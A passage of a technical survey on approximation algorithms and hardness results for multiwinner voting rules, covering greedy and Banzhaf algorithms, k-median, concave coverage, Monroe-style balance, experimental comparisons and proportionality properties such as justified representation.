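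Take a triangle as the graph and ρ = 10, so each block has 30 candidates. Two vertices cover all three edges, so with two seats the minimum total is at most 3. One vertex always leaves an edge uncovered, so with one seat the total is at least 31.

In large graphs, this gap hardly affects the satisfaction ratio. The election has ρn candidates for every vertex, so its maximum satisfaction is almost the product of n, ρn and the number of vertices. A loss of slightly more than ρn points is a tiny share of that total. A committee can therefore do badly on dissatisfaction and still be nearly optimal on satisfaction.

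The elections with random dummies give a stronger result. Adding more dummies raises the benchmark without changing the ranks of the original candidates that voters approve, which widens the gap between the two cases. Munagala and colleagues conclude that, unless NP = ZPP, no efficient algorithm achieves a factor of any fixed power of k. They also rule out a factor of ((m+1)/(k+1))^(1−δ) for any constant δ between 0 and 1.

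This is close to the best possible result. When we count ranks from 1, no committee has an average rank below 1, so the Banzhaf algorithm's approximation factor is at most (m+1)/(k+1). With m = 100 candidates and k = 10 seats, this bound is about 9.2.

### Why k-median is easier

The dissatisfaction version has the same form as the k-median problem, which asks for the k sites with the smallest total distance from clients to their nearest site. The k-median problem can be approximated within a constant factor if the distances form a metric, meaning that a direct route is never longer than a detour.

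*A Better-than-2 Approximation for k-Median Part II* (2026) attributes the first constant-factor approximation for k-median to Moses Charikar and colleagues. Local search, which swaps a few sites for others as long as this reduces the total distance, later achieved a factor of 3 + ε. *A Better-than-2 Approximation for k-Median Part I* (Buhai, Cohen-Addad and colleagues, 2026) lowered the factor to 1.95. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI announced an algorithm with factor 1 + 2/e + ε, or about 1.74. This is optimal, because achieving a factor below 1 + 2/e is NP-hard.

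That limit is closely related to the 1 − 1/e limit for approval ballots. The connection comes from placing each voter at distance 1 from the candidates they approve and at distance 3 from the others. These distances are consistent with a metric, because any indirect route from a voter to a candidate they do not approve has at least three steps of length 1. In Feige's elections, either some committee is at distance 1 from everyone, or every committee is at distance 3 from at least about 1/e of the voters. In the second case, the average distance is at least about (1 − 1/e) + 3/e = 1 + 2/e.

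Unlike distances in a metric, ranks don't satisfy the triangle inequality, so two voters who both rank one candidate highly can disagree widely about another. In the triangle election, one voter ranks the delegates of vertices 1 and 2 first and second, and another ranks the delegates of vertices 2 and 3 first and second. The first voter ranks the delegate of vertex 3 in position 32 or lower. If ranks were distances, that delegate would be in the first voter's top five, because the path through the delegate of vertex 2 and the second voter has length 2 + 1 + 2 = 5.

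Munagala and colleagues point out that every set of rankings fits some metric, so assuming that voters rank candidates by distance, such as political distance, excludes no elections. In one such metric, the distance between voter v and candidate c is 1 + r/m, where r is the rank v gives c, and the distance between any two voters or any two candidates is 2. All distances are between 1 and 2, so a detour through a third point has length at least 2 and is never shorter than the direct route. Each voter ranks the candidates in order of distance.

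A k-median algorithm would be useless with these distances. Every committee's total distance is at most twice the minimum, so a guarantee within a factor of 2 places no limit on the ranks of the representatives.

More specific assumptions do allow an exact algorithm. Single-peaked preferences are enough, and *Voting in Two-Crossing Elections* (2022) shows that two-crossing preferences are too. Preferences are two-crossing if the voters can be ordered so that, from first to last, the preference between any two candidates switches at most twice.

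Some best committee then has an assignment of voters to members in which no two members a and b represent voters in the order a, b, a, b along the line. If they did, and all four voters strictly preferred their own representative, the preference between a and b would switch three times. An algorithm can therefore compute the lowest dissatisfaction for each stretch of the line and each number of members, using the results for shorter stretches to compute those for longer ones.

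### Which version matters to a user

The strongest reason to prefer dissatisfaction under Borda scores is that adding irrelevant candidates does not change it. Faliszewski and colleagues observe that adding m candidates at the bottom of every ballot gives each voter m more points of satisfaction but leaves the ranks unchanged. In the table above, 96 such candidates raise the greedy algorithm's ratio from 83.3% to 99.5% without improving anyone's representation. Faliszewski and colleagues therefore compare algorithms by average rank in their experiments, and *Drawing a Map of Elections* also uses the dissatisfaction version.

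This objection does not apply to approval ballots. A candidate whom nobody approves adds no points, so the satisfaction ratio stays the same. The ratio also has a direct meaning, because it compares how many voters have a representative they approve under each committee.

Ratios of small ranks can exaggerate minor losses, which is a reason to measure satisfaction instead. In an election with 6,000 candidates, moving every voter from their first choice to their second doubles the average rank (the ratio is infinite if ranks start at 0), though most voters would hardly notice. Satisfaction is the better measure if a candidate near the top of a long list is worth almost as much as the favourite, as may be true of films or books in a large catalogue. It is a poor measure if each voter finds only a few candidates acceptable, but in that case Borda scores are also a doubtful choice.

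For most users of Borda scores, a bound on the average rank is more informative than either ratio. With 100 candidates and ten seats, the Banzhaf algorithm guarantees an average rank of at most 9.2, whether or not a much better committee exists. An organizer can judge directly whether that is good enough. If it is not, the remaining options, given the hardness results, are to solve the problem exactly, add seats, or rely on special structure in the preferences.

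The organizer can also check how far greedy's committee could be from optimal in a particular election. Greedy's marginal gains give an upper bound U on the optimal satisfaction, so no committee of k can have an average rank below m − U/n. In the six-voter election, U is 18, so the average rank is at least 4 − 18/6 = 1. Greedy's average rank of 1.5 is therefore at most 50% above the minimum.

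## Voters represented by more than one committee member

Under the Chamberlin–Courant rule, only a voter's favourite committee member counts. But a library user reads several journals, and a passenger on a long flight may watch three films. Skowron and colleagues therefore studied a more general objective. Suppose voter v gives the committee members s₁ ≥ s₂ ≥ … ≥ sₖ points. The voter's satisfaction is then

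α₁s₁ + α₂s₂ + … + αₖsₖ,

where the weights α₁, …, αₖ are non-negative and the same for everyone. The weights 1, 0, 0, … give the Chamberlin–Courant rule. If all weights are 1, the k candidates with the highest total scores win. Other weights can describe uncertainty. If each journal is on the shelf with probability p and the user reads the best one available, the weights are p, p(1 − p), p(1 − p)² and so on.

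The weights can change which committee wins. In the six-voter election, three voters rank the candidates a, c, d, b, and the other three rank them b, c, d, a. For two seats with weights 1 and w, the committee {a, b} scores 18 whatever w is, because every voter gives 0 points to the member they rank lower. The committee {a, c} scores 15 + 6w, so it wins if w is above 1/2. The greedy algorithm elects c and then a for any w (if ties go to a), so it is suboptimal only when w is below 1/2.

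### Weights that never increase

Skowron and colleagues prove that if α₁ ≥ α₂ ≥ … ≥ αₖ, total satisfaction is monotone and submodular, so the greedy algorithm keeps its 1 − 1/e guarantee.

Suppose voter v's satisfaction is the sum of their ℓ highest scores for committee members. Let u be the ℓ-th highest of these scores, or 0 if the committee has fewer than ℓ members. A new member c adds to the sum only if v scores c above u, so v gains max(0, s(v, c) − u). Since u never falls as the committee grows, the gain from adding c never rises.

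Second, any non-increasing weights give a combination of such sums. The weights 1, 1/2, 1/3, for example, give half of the best-one function plus a sixth of the best-two function plus a third of the best-three function. In general, the best-ℓ function has coefficient α_ℓ − α_(ℓ+1), except the last, which has coefficient αₖ. These coefficients are non-negative when the weights never increase, and non-negative combinations of submodular functions are submodular.

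For approval ballots, *More Efforts Towards Fixed-Parameter Approximability of Multiwinner Rules* (2025) shows that a voter's satisfaction is monotone and submodular if and only if that voter's weights never increase. Voters may have different weights.

With increasing weights such as 0, 1, a new member can add more satisfaction to a larger committee than to a smaller one contained in it. Under these weights, a voter's satisfaction is the score of their second-best member. Suppose a voter gives 10 points to a, 9 to b, 2 to c and 1 to d. Adding a to {c, d} raises satisfaction from 1 to 2, but adding a to {b, c, d} raises it from 2 to 9.

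Under these weights, a voter with an approval ballot is satisfied only if at least two approved candidates win. Greedy can then do arbitrarily badly. Suppose there are k candidates and, for each pair of them, one voter who approves just that pair. Another voter approves two other candidates, x and y, and nobody approves the remaining k candidates. No single candidate satisfies anyone, so greedy may start with x. It then adds y, after which no candidate has a positive gain, and it may fill the other seats with unapproved candidates. It satisfies one voter, while the best committee satisfies k(k − 1)/2.

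Other algorithms can also perform poorly. If each voter approves exactly two candidates, we can draw candidates as points and voters as lines between them, and the task is to find the k points with the most lines among them. The best algorithm that Skowron and colleagues cite for this problem can fall short of the optimum by a factor of about n^(1/4) on graphs with n points.

### The best s members under Borda scores

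Suppose each voter's best s members count equally and the scores are Borda scores. Munagala and colleagues proved that greedy then reaches at least

1 − 2s/(k+1)

of the optimum. This is better than 1 − 1/e when k + 1 is greater than 2es, or about 5.44s, so there must be between five and six seats for each representative a voter counts. The table compares it with the slightly stronger submodular guarantee for a given k, 1 − (1 − 1/k)ᵏ.

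| Members that count, s | Smallest k for which the Borda bound is better | Borda bound for 100 seats |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 98.0% |
| 2 | 11 | 96.0% |
| 3 | 16 | 94.1% |
| 5 | 27 | 90.1% |
| 10 | 54 | 80.2% |

As in the proof for one representative, the candidate the greedy algorithm adds is at least as good as the average candidate not yet on the committee. For each voter, let ρ be the rank of their s-th best committee member, and let x be the sum of the ranks of their best s members. Let R and X be the averages of ρ and x over all voters.

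1. A new member in position j, above ρ, replaces the s-th best and lowers x by ρ − j. As before, these reductions add up to ρ(ρ − 1)/2.
2. Existing members occupy s − 1 of those positions, so greedy cannot gain from them. We have to subtract their share, which is sρ − x. With one representative this is zero.
3. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality now applies to ρ, so the average of ρ² is at least R².
4. The worst of s ranks is at least their average, so R ≥ X/s.

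These steps show that filling the k-th seat lowers X by at least X²/(2s²(m+1)), unless X is already below the target. Induction then gives X ≤ 2s²(m+1)/(k+1). The induction starts at s seats, where the greedy algorithm is optimal because every member counts and it elects the highest scorers.

Step 4 weakens the bound considerably. In a random committee, a voter's t-th best member has an expected rank of t(m+1)/(k+1), so when s is large, the expected rank of the s-th best member is almost twice the average for the best s. The expected sum of the best s members' ranks is s(s+1)/2 · (m+1)/(k+1), and the bound for greedy is 4s/(s+1) times as large. The Banzhaf algorithm again does at least as well as the random committee. With 100 candidates, 20 seats and s = 2, the average rank of a voter's two best members is at most 7.2 under the Banzhaf algorithm, while the bound for greedy is 19.2.

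When each voter has one representative, no efficient algorithm can do much better than a random committee, even when a far better committee exists. This limit no longer applies when the number of representatives, s, is large. Munagala and colleagues give an algorithm whose expected sum of ranks is at most three times the minimum plus a term of order s^(3/2) · log s · (m+1)/(k+1). When the minimum is small, this improves on the other bounds, which grow as s².

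The algorithm solves a linear program that may give candidates fractions of a seat, then rounds the fractions at random. After rounding, a voter who should get s good members is typically about √s short, up to a logarithmic factor. The algorithm therefore reserves k/√s seats for randomly drawn candidates to make up the difference. The analysis requires k to be much larger than s^(3/2).

### Approval ballots and concave coverage

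With approval ballots, a voter's satisfaction depends only on the number x of committee members the voter approves, and equals φ(x) = α₁ + … + αₓ. We can scale the weights αᵢ so that φ(1) = 1. If the weights never increase, φ is concave, and maximizing total satisfaction is called the concave coverage problem. Manurangsi and Sornat (2026), in *Polynomial-Time Algorithm for Thiele Voting Rules with Voter Interval Preferences*, call the corresponding voting rules Thiele rules, after the Danish astronomer Thorvald Thiele.

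The best-known example is Proportional Approval Voting, which has weights 1, 1/2, 1/3, and so on. Suppose there are ten seats, and 60 voters approve one list of ten candidates while 40 approve another. The i-th member chosen from the first list adds 60/i points, and the i-th from the second adds 40/i. Six of the ten largest values come from the first list and four from the second, so each list wins seats in proportion to its support. The Chamberlin–Courant rule gives the same score to every committee with at least one member from each list. Skowron and colleagues point out that the greedy algorithm for the Proportional Approval Voting objective is an old voting rule, Sequential Proportional Approval Voting, which Sweden used briefly in the early 1900s.

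Barman and colleagues found the best possible approximation ratio for concave coverage. It is

min over x = 1, 2, 3, … of E[φ(Poisson(x))] / φ(x).

Here Poisson(x) is a random whole number with mean x that equals j with probability e^(−x) · xʲ/j!. The formula compares a voter who has exactly x approved members with one who has x on average but may have more or fewer. For every concave φ, a polynomial-time algorithm achieves this ratio. If φ(x)/x also tends to 0 as x grows, achieving a better ratio is NP-hard.

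If only one member counts, φ(x) is 1 whenever x is at least 1. A Poisson variable with mean 1 is zero with probability 1/e, so the ratio is 1 − 1/e. If up to two members count, the ratio is smallest at x = 2. A Poisson variable with mean 2 is 0 with probability e⁻² and 1 with probability 2e⁻², so expected satisfaction is 2 − 2e⁻² − 2e⁻² = 2 − 4e⁻². Dividing by φ(2) = 2 gives 1 − 2/e², or about 73%. If up to ℓ members count, the ratio is 1 − ℓ^ℓ e^(−ℓ)/ℓ!.

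| Satisfaction from x approved members | Best possible ratio |
|---|---|
| min(x, 1), the Chamberlin–Courant rule | 0.632 |
| min(x, 2) | 0.729 |
| min(x, 3) | 0.776 |
| min(x, 10) | 0.875 |
| 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/x, Proportional Approval Voting | 0.797 |
| log₂(1 + x) | 0.827 |

Szymon Dudycz and colleagues had already proved the ratio for Proportional Approval Voting in 2020, along with a matching hardness result. The ratio for logarithmic φ comes from *Accelerated Relax-and-Round for Concave Coverage Problems*. No concave φ has a ratio below 1 − 1/e, so the Chamberlin–Courant rule is the hardest case.

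The hardness proof generalizes Feige's. It shows that distinguishing elections where some committee gives every voter exactly x approved members from elections where no committee achieves an average satisfaction much above E[φ(Poisson(x))] is NP-hard. The minimum in the formula is attained at the x where this gap is widest.

### Why linear programming does better than greedy

The algorithm that reaches these ratios has two stages.

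1. **Relax:** Let each candidate c hold a fraction x_c of a seat, between 0 and 1, with the fractions adding up to k. A voter whose approved candidates hold y seats in total gets φ(y), where φ is linear between whole numbers. A linear program finds the best fractions. Its value is at least the true optimum, because every real committee is also allowed.
2. **Round:** Treat each x_c as the probability of electing c independently. Take two candidates with fractional seats and shift probability from one to the other until one of them has 0 or 1. In at least one of the two directions, expected total satisfaction does not fall, because submodularity makes it a convex function of the amount shifted. Repeating this step gives a committee of exactly k members.

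Suppose we round the linear program's solution by electing candidates independently, so that a voter has y approved members on average. The actual number varies less than a Poisson variable with the same mean. Since φ is concave, variation lowers expected satisfaction, so each voter's expected satisfaction is at least E[φ(Poisson(y))], compared with φ(y) in the linear program. The loss from rounding is therefore no greater than the formula gives. When ℓ, the number of members that count, is large, the number of approved members varies little relative to its mean, and the loss is only about 1/√(2πℓ).

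Greedy does not benefit from this averaging. *Tight Approximation Bounds for Maximum Multi-Coverage* (Barman, Fawzi and colleagues, 2019) shows this by starting from an election where greedy does badly when each voter has one representative. If up to ℓ members count for each voter, the paper replaces every candidate with ℓ identical copies and multiplies the number of seats by ℓ. Electing one copy does not reduce the gain from electing the next, so greedy can repeat each of its original poor choices ℓ times.

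In the earlier election with ten seats and 1,000 voters, greedy satisfied 660 voters and the best committee satisfied everyone. With two copies of each candidate, 20 seats and up to two members counting for each voter, greedy scores 1,320 of a possible 2,000 points. That is 66%, below the 73% that linear programming guarantees. As ℓ grows, the best possible ratio tends to 1, but greedy's remains 1 − 1/e. Greedy also falls short of the best possible ratio for Proportional Approval Voting. Barman and colleagues leave open whether a simple combinatorial algorithm could match linear programming.

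The copying argument does not work for Borda scores, because voters have to rank the copies in different positions and so can't give them all the top score.

Linear programming is slower than greedy, but *Accelerated Relax-and-Round for Concave Coverage Problems* narrows the difference. Its algorithm starts from the greedy committee, which achieves at least 1 − 1/e of the linear program's value, and improves the fractions by gradient steps on a smoothed objective. For a loss of at most ε in the ratio, the running time is roughly the total number of approvals times m/ε, up to a logarithmic factor, provided that total is at least on the order of m log m.

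Manurangsi and Sornat gave a polynomial-time algorithm that finds an optimal committee under any Thiele rule if the voters can be ordered so that every candidate's supporters are consecutive. This solved a ten-year-old problem, with key ideas from Google's Gemini model. They replace the limit on seats with a penalty subtracted from the score for each member. The linear program then has a whole-number solution, and a binary search finds a penalty at which either the best committee has k members or two committees tie for best, one with fewer than k members and one with more. If there is a tie, they combine the two into a committee of k. When scores without the penalty are plotted against committee size, the new committee lies on or above the straight line between the other two, so it is optimal.

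### Limits on how many voters each member represents

Another change to the rule keeps one representative per voter but restricts how many voters each member can represent. *Approximation Algorithms for BalancedCC Multiwinner Rules* (Brill, Faliszewski and colleagues, 2019) studies rules under which no member can represent more than X times as many voters as another. Setting X = 1 gives Monroe's rule if the committee size k divides the number of voters n, and removing the limit gives the Chamberlin–Courant rule.

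| Rule | Committee | Group sizes | Total Borda satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chamberlin–Courant | {a, b} | 5 and 1 | 30 |
| X = 2 | {a, c} | 4 and 2 | 28 |
| Monroe | {a, e} | 3 and 3 | 25 |

When an airline chooses films, the Chamberlin–Courant rule may pick a single blockbuster for most of the passengers. With a limit on X, the airline must offer them a wider choice.

The ordinary greedy algorithm is awkward here because it would have to find a new balanced assignment for each candidate it considers, and Brill and colleagues note that proving a guarantee for it may be difficult. They instead adapt Greedy Monroe, which permanently assigns a group of voters to each new member. The organizer sets the group sizes in advance. In each round, the algorithm forms a group of the set size for each remaining candidate from the unassigned voters who like that candidate most. It then elects the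 candidate whose group is most satisfied.

With equal groups and Borda scores, the method reaches about

1 − (k − 1)/(2(m − 1)) − Hₖ/k

of the optimum, where Hₖ = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k. This is 66% for ten seats and 100 candidates, and 95% for 460 seats and 6,000 candidates. The same committee and assignment satisfy the limit for every X if k divides n, and the ratio still holds because the proof compares greedy with giving everyone their first choice.

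The term Hₖ/k arises because the algorithm has fewer voters to choose from in each round. When j groups remain, it can guarantee the next group only a representative from about the top 1/j of the candidates, so the last group has no useful guarantee. If X is greater than 1, later groups can be smaller, which reduces this loss. Brill and colleagues give a polynomial-time method for choosing group sizes that give a good guarantee whatever the voters' preferences, but show that finding the best sizes for a particular election is NP-hard. In their experiments, trying a small set of size schedules and keeping the best committee gave very good results.

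## Greedy committees in experiments and as a voting rule

The elections where the greedy algorithm comes close to its worst case have carefully arranged ballots. On more ordinary ballots, it usually comes within a few per cent of the highest possible satisfaction, and often much closer. Whether it is a good voting rule also depends on which candidates it elects.

### How close greedy comes to the optimum

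Skowron and colleagues tested the greedy algorithm on five collections of real preferences and three kinds of artificial ones. The real data covered sushi, films, university courses and figure skaters. Most elections had 10 candidates, 100 voters and either three or six seats, with 500 elections for each combination. For comparison, they used an integer program to find the best committee. In every setting, greedy averaged at least 99% of the optimum, and in most it averaged almost exactly 100%.

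They also compared each committee with an ideal in which every voter gets their first choice. This ideal is often impossible, so even the best committee can fall well short of it. The comparison is still useful in elections too large to solve exactly, because a committee's share of the ideal is never higher than its share of the optimum.

The table shows elections with ten candidates and three seats under Borda scores. The random-committee benchmark is an average rank of 11/4 = 2.75, or 80.6% of ideal satisfaction. Dividing this by the optimum's share of the ideal shows roughly how well a single random committee does relative to the optimum.

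| Ballots | Optimum, share of the ideal | Random committee, share of the optimum | Greedy, share of the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Films | 97% | about 83% | about 100% |
| Ten kinds of sushi | 92% | about 88% | about 100% |
| Artificial, some voters copy others | 90% | about 90% | 99% |
| Artificial, every ranking equally likely | 85% | about 95% | about 100% |

A score of 99% is less impressive when a randomly chosen committee scores 95%. Greedy's result is more meaningful for films, where voters' tastes are similar enough that choosing a good committee matters.

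These elections are also so small that a computer could check every committee, since there are only 120 ways to choose three candidates from ten. The best of 100 random committees averaged at least 99% of the optimum too. Many of the original rankings were incomplete, and Skowron and colleagues filled the gaps using rankings of similar voters, which may make the voters look more alike than they are.

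The published three-seat figures for greedy are inconsistent. Its film committees are listed at about 100% of the optimum but only 92% of the ideal, although the optimum is listed at 97% of the ideal. The six-seat figures are consistent, with greedy at 96% to 100% of the ideal.

For larger elections, Skowron and colleagues reported results for a variant of greedy that keeps several partial committees and extends them all. Raising the number of voters from 1,000 to 10,000 made almost no difference to the share of the ideal it achieved. In their tests with 10,000 voters, 100 candidates and 30 seats, ordinary greedy took 0.4 seconds on a basic PC, while the version for Monroe's rule took almost an hour and a half.

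### Improving on greedy's committee

Faliszewski, Slinko and colleagues (2016) ran a harder test in *Achieving Fully Proportional Representation by Clustering Voters*, with 100 candidates, 100 voters and mostly three or five seats. They generated the ballots with an urn model, in which each ranking cast becomes more likely for later voters. Besides Borda scores, they used a much flatter scoring function and a much steeper one, under which a tenth choice is worth about half as much as a first.

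The greedy algorithm's median result was usually at least 95% of the optimum, but it was usually the worst of the six methods compared. The other five all extend greedy in some way.

One of the extensions treats the committee as a way of dividing voters into groups:

1. Assign every voter to their favourite member of the current committee.
2. Within each group of voters, find the candidate with the highest total score.
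3. Make these candidates the new committee, and repeat until nothing changes.

Total satisfaction rises with every change, so the process eventually stops. It corrects the greedy result in the six-voter election, where three voters rank the candidates a, c, d, b and the other three rank them b, c, d, a. Greedy elects {a, c}, and the second group is assigned to c. But b scores highest within that group, so b replaces c in one step, giving the optimal committee {a, b}.

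In the experiments, clustering improved greedy's results less often, and by smaller amounts, than those of methods with some randomness. Greedy's committee is often good enough that clustering can't improve it, even when a quite different committee would be better. The best method mixed random choices into greedy. The chance of a random pick was 75% in the first round, 56% in the second and so on. The method repeated this process ten times and then applied clustering to the results.

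The 2016 study did not include the Banzhaf algorithm, which chooses each member assuming random candidates will fill the remaining seats. Munagala and colleagues report that the Banzhaf algorithm beat greedy on most instances in the experiments of the 2018 paper that proposed it.

### Where the elected candidates stand

*What Do Multiwinner Voting Rules Do?* shows which candidates greedy favours, which total satisfaction does not reveal. Voters and candidates are points on a plane, which could represent opinions on two political issues, and voters prefer candidates who are closer to them. Each election has 200 voters, 200 candidates and 20 seats. The experiments cover 10,000 elections for each of four ways of placing the points, and maps show how often candidates in each part of the plane win.

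The maps for greedy have a spike at the centre because greedy always elects the Borda winner first, and in these elections that candidate is almost always a centrist. Candidates close to the first winner add little, so the next members tend to stand some distance away, forming rings around the centre. The exact Chamberlin–Courant rule also produces rings, but they are much fainter.

To check individual elections, the experiments also counted the winners in each quarter of the plane. All four placements are symmetric, so a representative committee should have about five members in each quarter. The table gives the average variance of the four counts, where 0 means exactly five in each.

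| Method | Points spread evenly over a square | Points in four clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Exact Chamberlin–Courant rule | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| Algorithm P, best of many thresholds | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Greedy | 1.02 | 1.13 |
| Algorithm P, one threshold | 2.55 | 2.38 |
| The 20 candidates with the most first places | 3.29 | 2.79 |

Greedy's committees are slightly less balanced than the exact rule's, but still well spread out. Algorithm P, which treats each voter as approving their top candidates up to a fixed threshold, does much worse with a single threshold. Trying many thresholds and keeping the best committee brought it closest to the exact rule, but the paper has no explanation for this.

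Low variance is a weak test, since a committee can be balanced between the quarters and still represent the voters within each quarter badly. Even so, anyone adopting the greedy algorithm should know that it almost always elects a centrist.

### Adding seats without removing anyone

Greedy is committee monotone, which means that everyone already elected keeps their place when seats are added. The exact rule does not have this property. In the six-voter election, it elects c when there is one seat but a and b when there are two, so c drops out when the second seat is added.

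Monotonicity matters most for shortlists. If a prize jury decides to invite six finalists instead of five, dropping one of the original five would be strange. Monotonicity matters less for a parliament whose size is fixed before the vote.

Committee monotonicity can also make the result worse. In an example from Munagala and colleagues, every voter ranks the moderates near the middle of the ballot and the divisive candidates above or below them. Any committee-monotone method is then at least 1.5% above the random-committee benchmark with either one seat or two. The average ranks for a long list of candidates show why.

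| Committee | Average rank, as a share of the list | Random-committee benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| One moderate | 46.5% | 50% |
| One divisive candidate | 50.8% | 50% |
| Two moderates | 43.5% | 33.3% |
| One of each | 33.8% | 33.3% |
| Two divisive candidates | 32.7% | 33.3% |

With one seat, the exact rule elects a moderate, and with two seats it elects two divisive candidates. It does better than the benchmark in both cases. A method that never removes a candidate cannot switch from the moderate to the divisive pair. If it starts with a divisive candidate, it does 1.5% worse than the benchmark with one seat, and if it starts with a moderate, it does at least 1.5% worse with two.

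A loss of 1.5% is small compared with greedy's worst case, which is almost twice the benchmark. The example does not show whether another committee-monotone method could have a much better guarantee than greedy.

### Groups large enough for a seat

With approval ballots, greedy also protects minorities that are large enough. If there are n voters and k seats, a group of n/k voters can claim one seat as its fair share. A committee provides justified representation if, whenever everyone in such a group approves the same candidate, at least one of them approves a member of the committee. Peters, Vaish and Yadav (2026), in *Finding Representative and Approximately Efficient Committees*, attribute this condition to a 2017 paper by Haris Aziz and colleagues.

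Greedy always satisfies justified representation. Suppose instead that after k rounds, at least n/k voters who all approve candidate c have no representative. Then c has no seat, and adding c in any round would have given all of these voters a representative. Since greedy picks the candidate who represents the most new voters, each round must have given a representative to at least n/k new voters. Over k rounds that makes at least n voters, the entire electorate, which contradicts the assumption that some voters have no representative.

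The exact rule satisfies the condition too. If its committee left out such a group, it would represent fewer than n voters, so some member would be the only representative of fewer than n/k voters. Replacing that member with c would increase the number of voters represented, which is impossible because the exact rule's committee already represents as many as possible.

A good approximation ratio alone does not provide this protection. Suppose 100 voters form ten groups of ten, each with its own candidates, and there are ten seats. A committee that gives one group two members and another group none still reaches 90% of the optimum but leaves out a group large enough for a seat. For Proportional Approval Voting, which also rewards additional approved members, Peters and colleagues show that an algorithm with the best possible ratio can fail this way.

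Justified representation guarantees only one member, however large the group is. Suppose there are ten seats, 90 voters all approve the same ten candidates, and each of the other ten voters approves a different candidate. Greedy elects one candidate for the 90 voters and fills the other nine seats with candidates who have a single supporter each, because a voter's second representative adds nothing to the score. Stronger versions of the condition would require at least one of the 90 voters to have nine approved members. Greedy fails them, and the exact rule fails them for the same reason.

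### When a third of the voters prefer someone else

The same idea applies to ranked ballots. A candidate blocks a committee if at least n/k voters prefer that candidate to every member. Munagala and colleagues say a committee with no blocking candidate is in the core. *What Voting Rules Actually Do* (Caiata, Armstrong and Larson, 2025) calls such a committee locally stable and uses "core" for a stronger condition. With approval ballots, a voter prefers a candidate to every member only if they approve that candidate and no one on the committee, so having no blocking candidate is the same as satisfying justified representation.

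When voters rank the candidates, some elections have no such committee. Munagala and colleagues therefore consider an approximate version, in which a blocking candidate needs the support of at least αn/k voters for some α ≥ 1. Earlier work had shown that a committee with α = 16 always exists and is quick to find, but for any α below 2 there are elections without one.

A committee in the approximate core also has a good average rank. For each candidate outside the committee, fewer than αn/k voters prefer that candidate to every member. There are m − k such candidates, so the average voter prefers fewer than α(m − k)/k of them to their representative. The average rank is then at most α(m + 1)/k, slightly more than α times the benchmark.

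The converse is false. Munagala and colleagues give an example with 100 candidates and ten seats. Two candidates, x and y, have special positions, and the other 98 appear in every possible order.

| Share of voters | Position of x | Position of y |
|---|---|---|
| One third | 1st | 2nd |
| One third | 100th | 1st |
| One third | 100th | 99th |

Greedy elects y first. After that, adding x would only move the first third of the voters from their second choice to their first, which lowers the average rank by 1/3. In each of the nine remaining rounds, an ordinary candidate lowers the average by at least 0.36 by helping the last third, who are poorly represented, so greedy never elects x. The best committee and the Banzhaf algorithm's committee also exclude x.

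A third of the voters would then prefer x to every committee member, although a tenth is enough for a seat. In larger elections of this kind, the blocking group is k/3 times the size needed for a seat, so neither the greedy rule nor the exact rule guarantees a committee in the approximate core for any fixed α.

How serious this is depends on what we think voters are owed. The blocking voters already have their second choice out of 100. The core depends on how many people would gain from a change but not how much, while Borda scores add up the size of everyone's gains. A bloc this large could reasonably object if its favourite had no seat in a parliament, but the same complaint seems trivial for a selection of films.

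### Ties and single votes

Greedy needs a rule for breaking ties, and the choice of rule can change who wins. In the six-voter election, a and b tie for the second seat. Ties are common with approval ballots because marginal gains are whole numbers of voters. The experiments on the plane broke ties at random, while other work on greedy uses a fixed order of candidates. A fixed order makes the result reproducible but favours candidates near the top.

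Faliszewski, Gawron and Kusek (2026) proved in *Robustness of Approval-Based Multiwinner Voting Rules* that adding, removing or moving one approval can replace greedy's entire committee. Their example for three seats has nine voters in a 3 × 3 square, where everyone in row i approves aᵢ and everyone in column j approves bⱼ. A tenth voter approves only b₁.

Greedy first elects b₁, who has four supporters. Each a-candidate then has only two supporters without a representative, while b₂ and b₃ still have three each, so greedy elects all three b-candidates. If the tenth voter approves a₁ instead of b₁, greedy elects the three a-candidates by the same reasoning. The only ties in either count are between candidates who both win, so tie-breaking does not cause the change in committee. The same construction works for any number of seats.

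Electing the k candidates with the most approvals is much more stable, since changing one approval replaces at most one member. The exact Chamberlin–Courant rule is as sensitive as greedy. In the example, both committees represent at least nine of the ten voters after any of these changes, so the voters as a whole lose very little, but the candidates win or lose all their seats because of one vote.

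Faliszewski and colleagues showed that it is hard to determine how close a particular election is to such a change. For greedy, deciding whether a given number of added approvals can change the committee is NP-complete, and the same is true for removing or moving approvals. An organizer who worries about counting errors therefore has no efficient general method for calculating the margin of victory, but can easily check any particular correction by running greedy again.

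### Incomplete ballots

Skowron and colleagues also tested truncated ballots, giving unlisted candidates 0 points. They used 1,000 voters and the variant of greedy that keeps several partial committees. For film preferences, this variant did as well with each voter's top three of 100 films as with complete rankings. With 20 films and four seats, about two films per voter were enough. Artificial ballots had to be longer, and with 20 candidates, results kept improving until voters listed about eight.

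Giving unlisted candidates 0 points may be unfair to one whom many voters would have ranked just below their listed favourites. Lu and Boutilier, in *Multi-winner Social Choice with Incomplete Preferences*, instead consider every way of completing the ballots. In each round, they calculate each candidate's maximum regret, the most by which some rival could turn out to be a better addition, and elect the candidate with the smallest.

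Suppose the six voters list only their top two candidates, with three listing a then c and three listing b then c. Candidate c certainly has 12 points. Candidate a has 9 points from the first group and at most 1 from each voter in the second, so a has at most 12, as does b. Electing c therefore has no regret. In the second round, a and b would each certainly add 3 points and d would add none, so electing either a or b has no regret.

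When the regret is zero in every round, the method elects a committee that greedy could have elected from complete ballots, whatever the missing preferences are. When the regret is small but positive, the weaker guarantee for slightly inaccurate greedy choices applies. For example, if the regret in each round is at most 10% of what the chosen candidate is certain to add, the committee reaches at least about 60% of the optimum.

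Lu and Boutilier use greedy choices here because finding the whole committee with the smallest regret is NP-hard. Even calculating the maximum regret of a given committee is NP-hard. Their method also helps decide which further questions to ask voters, and in their experiments it found very good committees with relatively little information.

### When someone finds a better committee

If the law requires the committee with the highest satisfaction, a losing party that finds a better committee than the one the greedy algorithm chose has a strong case for challenging the result. Xiao and Sikdar answered such challenges by adding seats. Skowron and colleagues warn that a challenge could cause political deadlock, and suggest two other ways to avoid it.

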